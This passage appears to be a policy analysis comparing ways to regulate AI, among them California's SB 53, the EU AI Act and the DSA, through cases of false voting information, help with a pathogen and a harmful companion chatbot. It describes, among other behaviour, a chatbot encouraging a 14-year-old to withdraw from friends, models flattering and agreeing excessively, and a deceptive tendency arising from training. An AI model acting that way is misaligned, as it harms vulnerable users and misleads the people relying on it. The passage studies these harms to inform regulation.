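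SB 53's main duties apply to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with its affiliates, had annual revenue of over $500 million. The company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

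California therefore combines a test of the model with a test of the company. In 2025, Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a model-based trigger with company-wide duties could be a sensible intermediate step. They would prefer to rely on the company's spending alone, partly because computing thresholds go out of date. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, was a small model that spent extra time reasoning before it answered. It beat many of the leading models at coding and mathematics, although its training almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

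Ball and Ramakrishnan also warn that rules applying only once a model has a dangerous capability would give developers a reason not to look for it. This objection applies to any duty on virology or cyberattacks, but a legislator can largely avoid the problem by requiring every large developer to run the tests and using the results to decide what else the developer must do.

Their best argument for covering the developer involves two models. One is a powerful agent that knows nothing about making biological weapons, and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. Each might pass its own safety assessment, but someone inside the company could do serious harm by using them together. Separating virology from a model's other capabilities, as GRAM does, would not remove this risk if the developer kept both parts. A duty on the developer can cover how it stores them and which employees may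 combine them.

A company-wide duty also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly fine-tune, combine and adjust their models, so a rule that applies to each new model invites arguments about which changes create one. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest regular reports on dangerous capabilities in any of the company's models, with extra reports before major decisions.

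They consider the objection that a developer might split its spending among several companies to keep each below the threshold. They answer that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few leading developers an evasion would be obvious. This is convincing for the largest companies, but accounting choices could matter more for those near the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could hide substantial parts of their work by leaving out repeated computations and abandoned versions of a model. A spending threshold would likewise need rules about which costs count.

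The more serious objection is that dangerous capabilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach would not be enough in that case and that they have no very good answer for regulating everyone else.

ARI criticises the existing state laws for a different reason, because developers largely write the safety frameworks they then have to follow. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, ARI complains that no law requires these frameworks to address the risks adequately. It also accuses each of the three leading developers of abandoning or working around its own safety commitments. Publishing the frameworks lets outsiders notice such a change, but it doesn't prevent a company from publishing a weak one.

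Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals that would let the federal government block dangerous models, though none of the proposals had become law by early December. According to Lawfare, officials are also considering an industry-run body, supervised by the government, whose rules would bind all the leading developers. The state laws may not last in their present form, because a presidential order of December 2025 sought to override state regulation of AI (Hoover Institution, 2026).

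### Regulating the use

Wang and colleagues want most rules to apply to how people use AI and the consequences, whatever the technology. They cite the EU's law on genetically modified crops as an example of regulating a technology instead. The law targeted plants altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation. This also produced crops with commercially useful new traits, possibly with equal or greater risks.

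A duty that applies only when the model searches the web has the same weakness, whereas a duty to give voters accurate information would also cover answers it gives without searching.

Rules on use work best when an identifiable organisation is responsible for the use, such as a bank that assesses loan applications. That organisation knows what a good result looks like and often already has a regulator, but it may know little about the model it has rented. The AI Act partly addresses this by requiring model developers to explain their models' capabilities and limits to companies that build on them, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out.

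Such rules can also cover far too much. Ball and Ramakrishnan examine HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments where AI materially affected people's access to jobs or to services such as banking. As worded, the bill might have required a company to complete an assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. In the EU, most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses do not apply yet. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that legislators postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

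The main difficulty with regulating by use is that some harms are not specific to one application. Skill at cyberattacks can emerge from general progress in coding, and criminals who use it will not comply with requirements such as impact assessments. A tendency to deceive people would probably come from training and then appear in a tutoring app, a legal assistant and a coding tool. The companies behind those products would be poorly placed to find the cause or correct it.

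Wang and colleagues would allow rules on the technology itself as a last resort, if rules on use are impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harm. They suggest that biological weapons might meet these conditions. They therefore disagree with supporters of whole-model duties mostly about how many risks meet them.

### False voting information

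Suppose a chatbot tells a voter the wrong registration deadline. The table compares a duty on web search with the three broader options.

| Target | Who can act | What it would miss | What it would regulate needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The chatbot company, through its search tool and logs | Wrong answers from memory | Searches on other subjects, unless the duty is limited to elections |
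| Whole model | The developer, by retraining | Errors that come from outdated web pages | The same model in a coding tool |
| Developer | A large developer, through its testing procedures | A small company's election chatbot | Products that voters never use |
| Informing voters | Any organisation that offers the answers | Casual questions to a general chatbot, if the rule covers only election services | A village newsletter that drafts its voting guide with AI |

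The existing laws on models and developers do little here. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and even a weak model can get a deadline wrong. A deliberate campaign to manipulate voters would fit the definition better. SB 53 applies even less, because it defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

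The best choice is a duty on the use. It would apply to chatbots above a size threshold like the one in the EU's Digital Services Act, and would cover answers with and without a search. A rule on search alone would be easier to check, and could be a reasonable first step if auditors also tracked how often the model searched.

### Help with a pathogen

Here someone wants a chatbot's help to make a virus more dangerous.

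| Target | Who can act | What it would miss | What it would regulate needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The chatbot company, by blocking pages or queries | Knowledge in the weights | Searches by vaccine researchers |
| Whole model | The developer, through data filtering, gates and protection of the weights | Small specialised models and altered copies | Harmless functions that have to wait for the same assessment |
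| Developer | A large developer, including through staff vetting | Smaller developers | Research teams that do no work on biology |
| Making the pathogen | Laboratories, suppliers of biological materials and the police | The chatbot's advice, until someone acts on it | Legitimate laboratories that need licences |

The main duty should cover the whole model. Only the developer can find out before release what knowledge the model contains, and punishing an attacker afterwards would be too late. A separate duty should cover the developer, to deal with theft and insider threats.

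Controls outside AI still matter. Wang and colleagues describe a "risk chain" that runs from a harmful idea to a genetic design, a live organism and its release. Even with a chatbot's help, an attacker probably still needs materials and a laboratory, so regulators can screen orders and license researchers. But AI might suggest readily available materials that nobody screens, in which case regulators would have to revise the controls as models improve.

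### Harmful companionship for a minor

In the third case, a 14-year-old spends hours each night talking to a chatbot that encourages the child to withdraw from friends.

| Target | Who can act | What it would miss | What it would regulate needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | The chatbot company | Almost all of the harm, which needs no search | Searches for homework |
| Whole model | The developer, by training it to flatter less and recognise distress | Design choices such as notifications and a romantic persona | The model in business software |
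| Developer | A large developer | A small companion app that rents its model | Products that children do not use |
| Companionship for minors | Any company that offers the chatbot to children | Children who pass as adults | Adults who have to prove their age |

A duty on the use is the most promising option because the company that offers the chatbot controls its persona, memory and notifications. The definition should not depend on whether the company markets the product as a companion. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, comes close to this by covering chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with exceptions for some products such as customer-service bots.

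The model's developer should have some responsibility too, because a small app company that rents a model can't retrain it to stop agreeing with everything a lonely child writes.

EU law partly addresses this. The AI Act bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and authorities began enforcing the ban in August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The ban suits extreme cases better than a chatbot that is merely too agreeable. Chatbots must also tell users that they are not human, but this will probably do little to protect a child who already knows that.

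### When the DSA and the AI Act cover the same model

ChatGPT is a designated search engine under the DSA, and it runs on general-purpose models that the AI Act regulates. Both laws require companies to assess "systemic risks", but they use the term slightly differently. CMPF, a research centre on media freedom, notes that the DSA does not expressly define it. The DSA's list includes risks to elections and mental well-being, and the risks do not have to come from an especially capable model.

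The AI Act's recitals are meant to avoid duplicate duties. When a company builds a model into a service designated under the DSA, the DSA's risk rules apply, and the corresponding AI Act duties "should be presumed to be fulfilled" unless significant systemic risks emerge that the DSA does not cover (*Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act*, ai-act-law.eu).

One assessment under the DSA may therefore be enough for false voting information in search answers. That assessment would be a poor reason to skip the AI Act's assessment of pathogens, because OpenAI's models also run in other companies' products, and someone who stole the weights would not need ChatGPT. The timing also differs. The DSA requires an assessment every year and before certain new functions, while the code requires one before a model reaches the market. A court might also give the recital little weight, since Article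 55 itself contains no exemption for designated services.

The presumption also makes it harder to read ChatGPT's designation narrowly. If OpenAI argued that its DSA duties cover only answers that use web search, it could hardly claim that the same duties satisfy the AI Act for the rest of ChatGPT. The risk in the child's conversations could then go unassessed under both laws, because the conversations involve no search and excessive agreeableness is not clearly one of the four risks that the code always requires companies to assess, unless it amounts to harmful manipulation.

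The same institution enforces both laws in this case. Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the AI Office alone supervises AI systems that are, or are built into, designated platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems whose provider developed the underlying model. The office is part of the Commission, which enforces the DSA's extra duties. A bank that builds its own chatbot on a rented model would usually answer to a national authority. If that authority can't complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever the office considers relevant.

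Overlap can also close gaps, such as the one that left the standalone Grok app outside the DSA's rules for X. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban applies whether or not the system belongs to a social network, much like the UK's planned rule on illegal content from chatbots.
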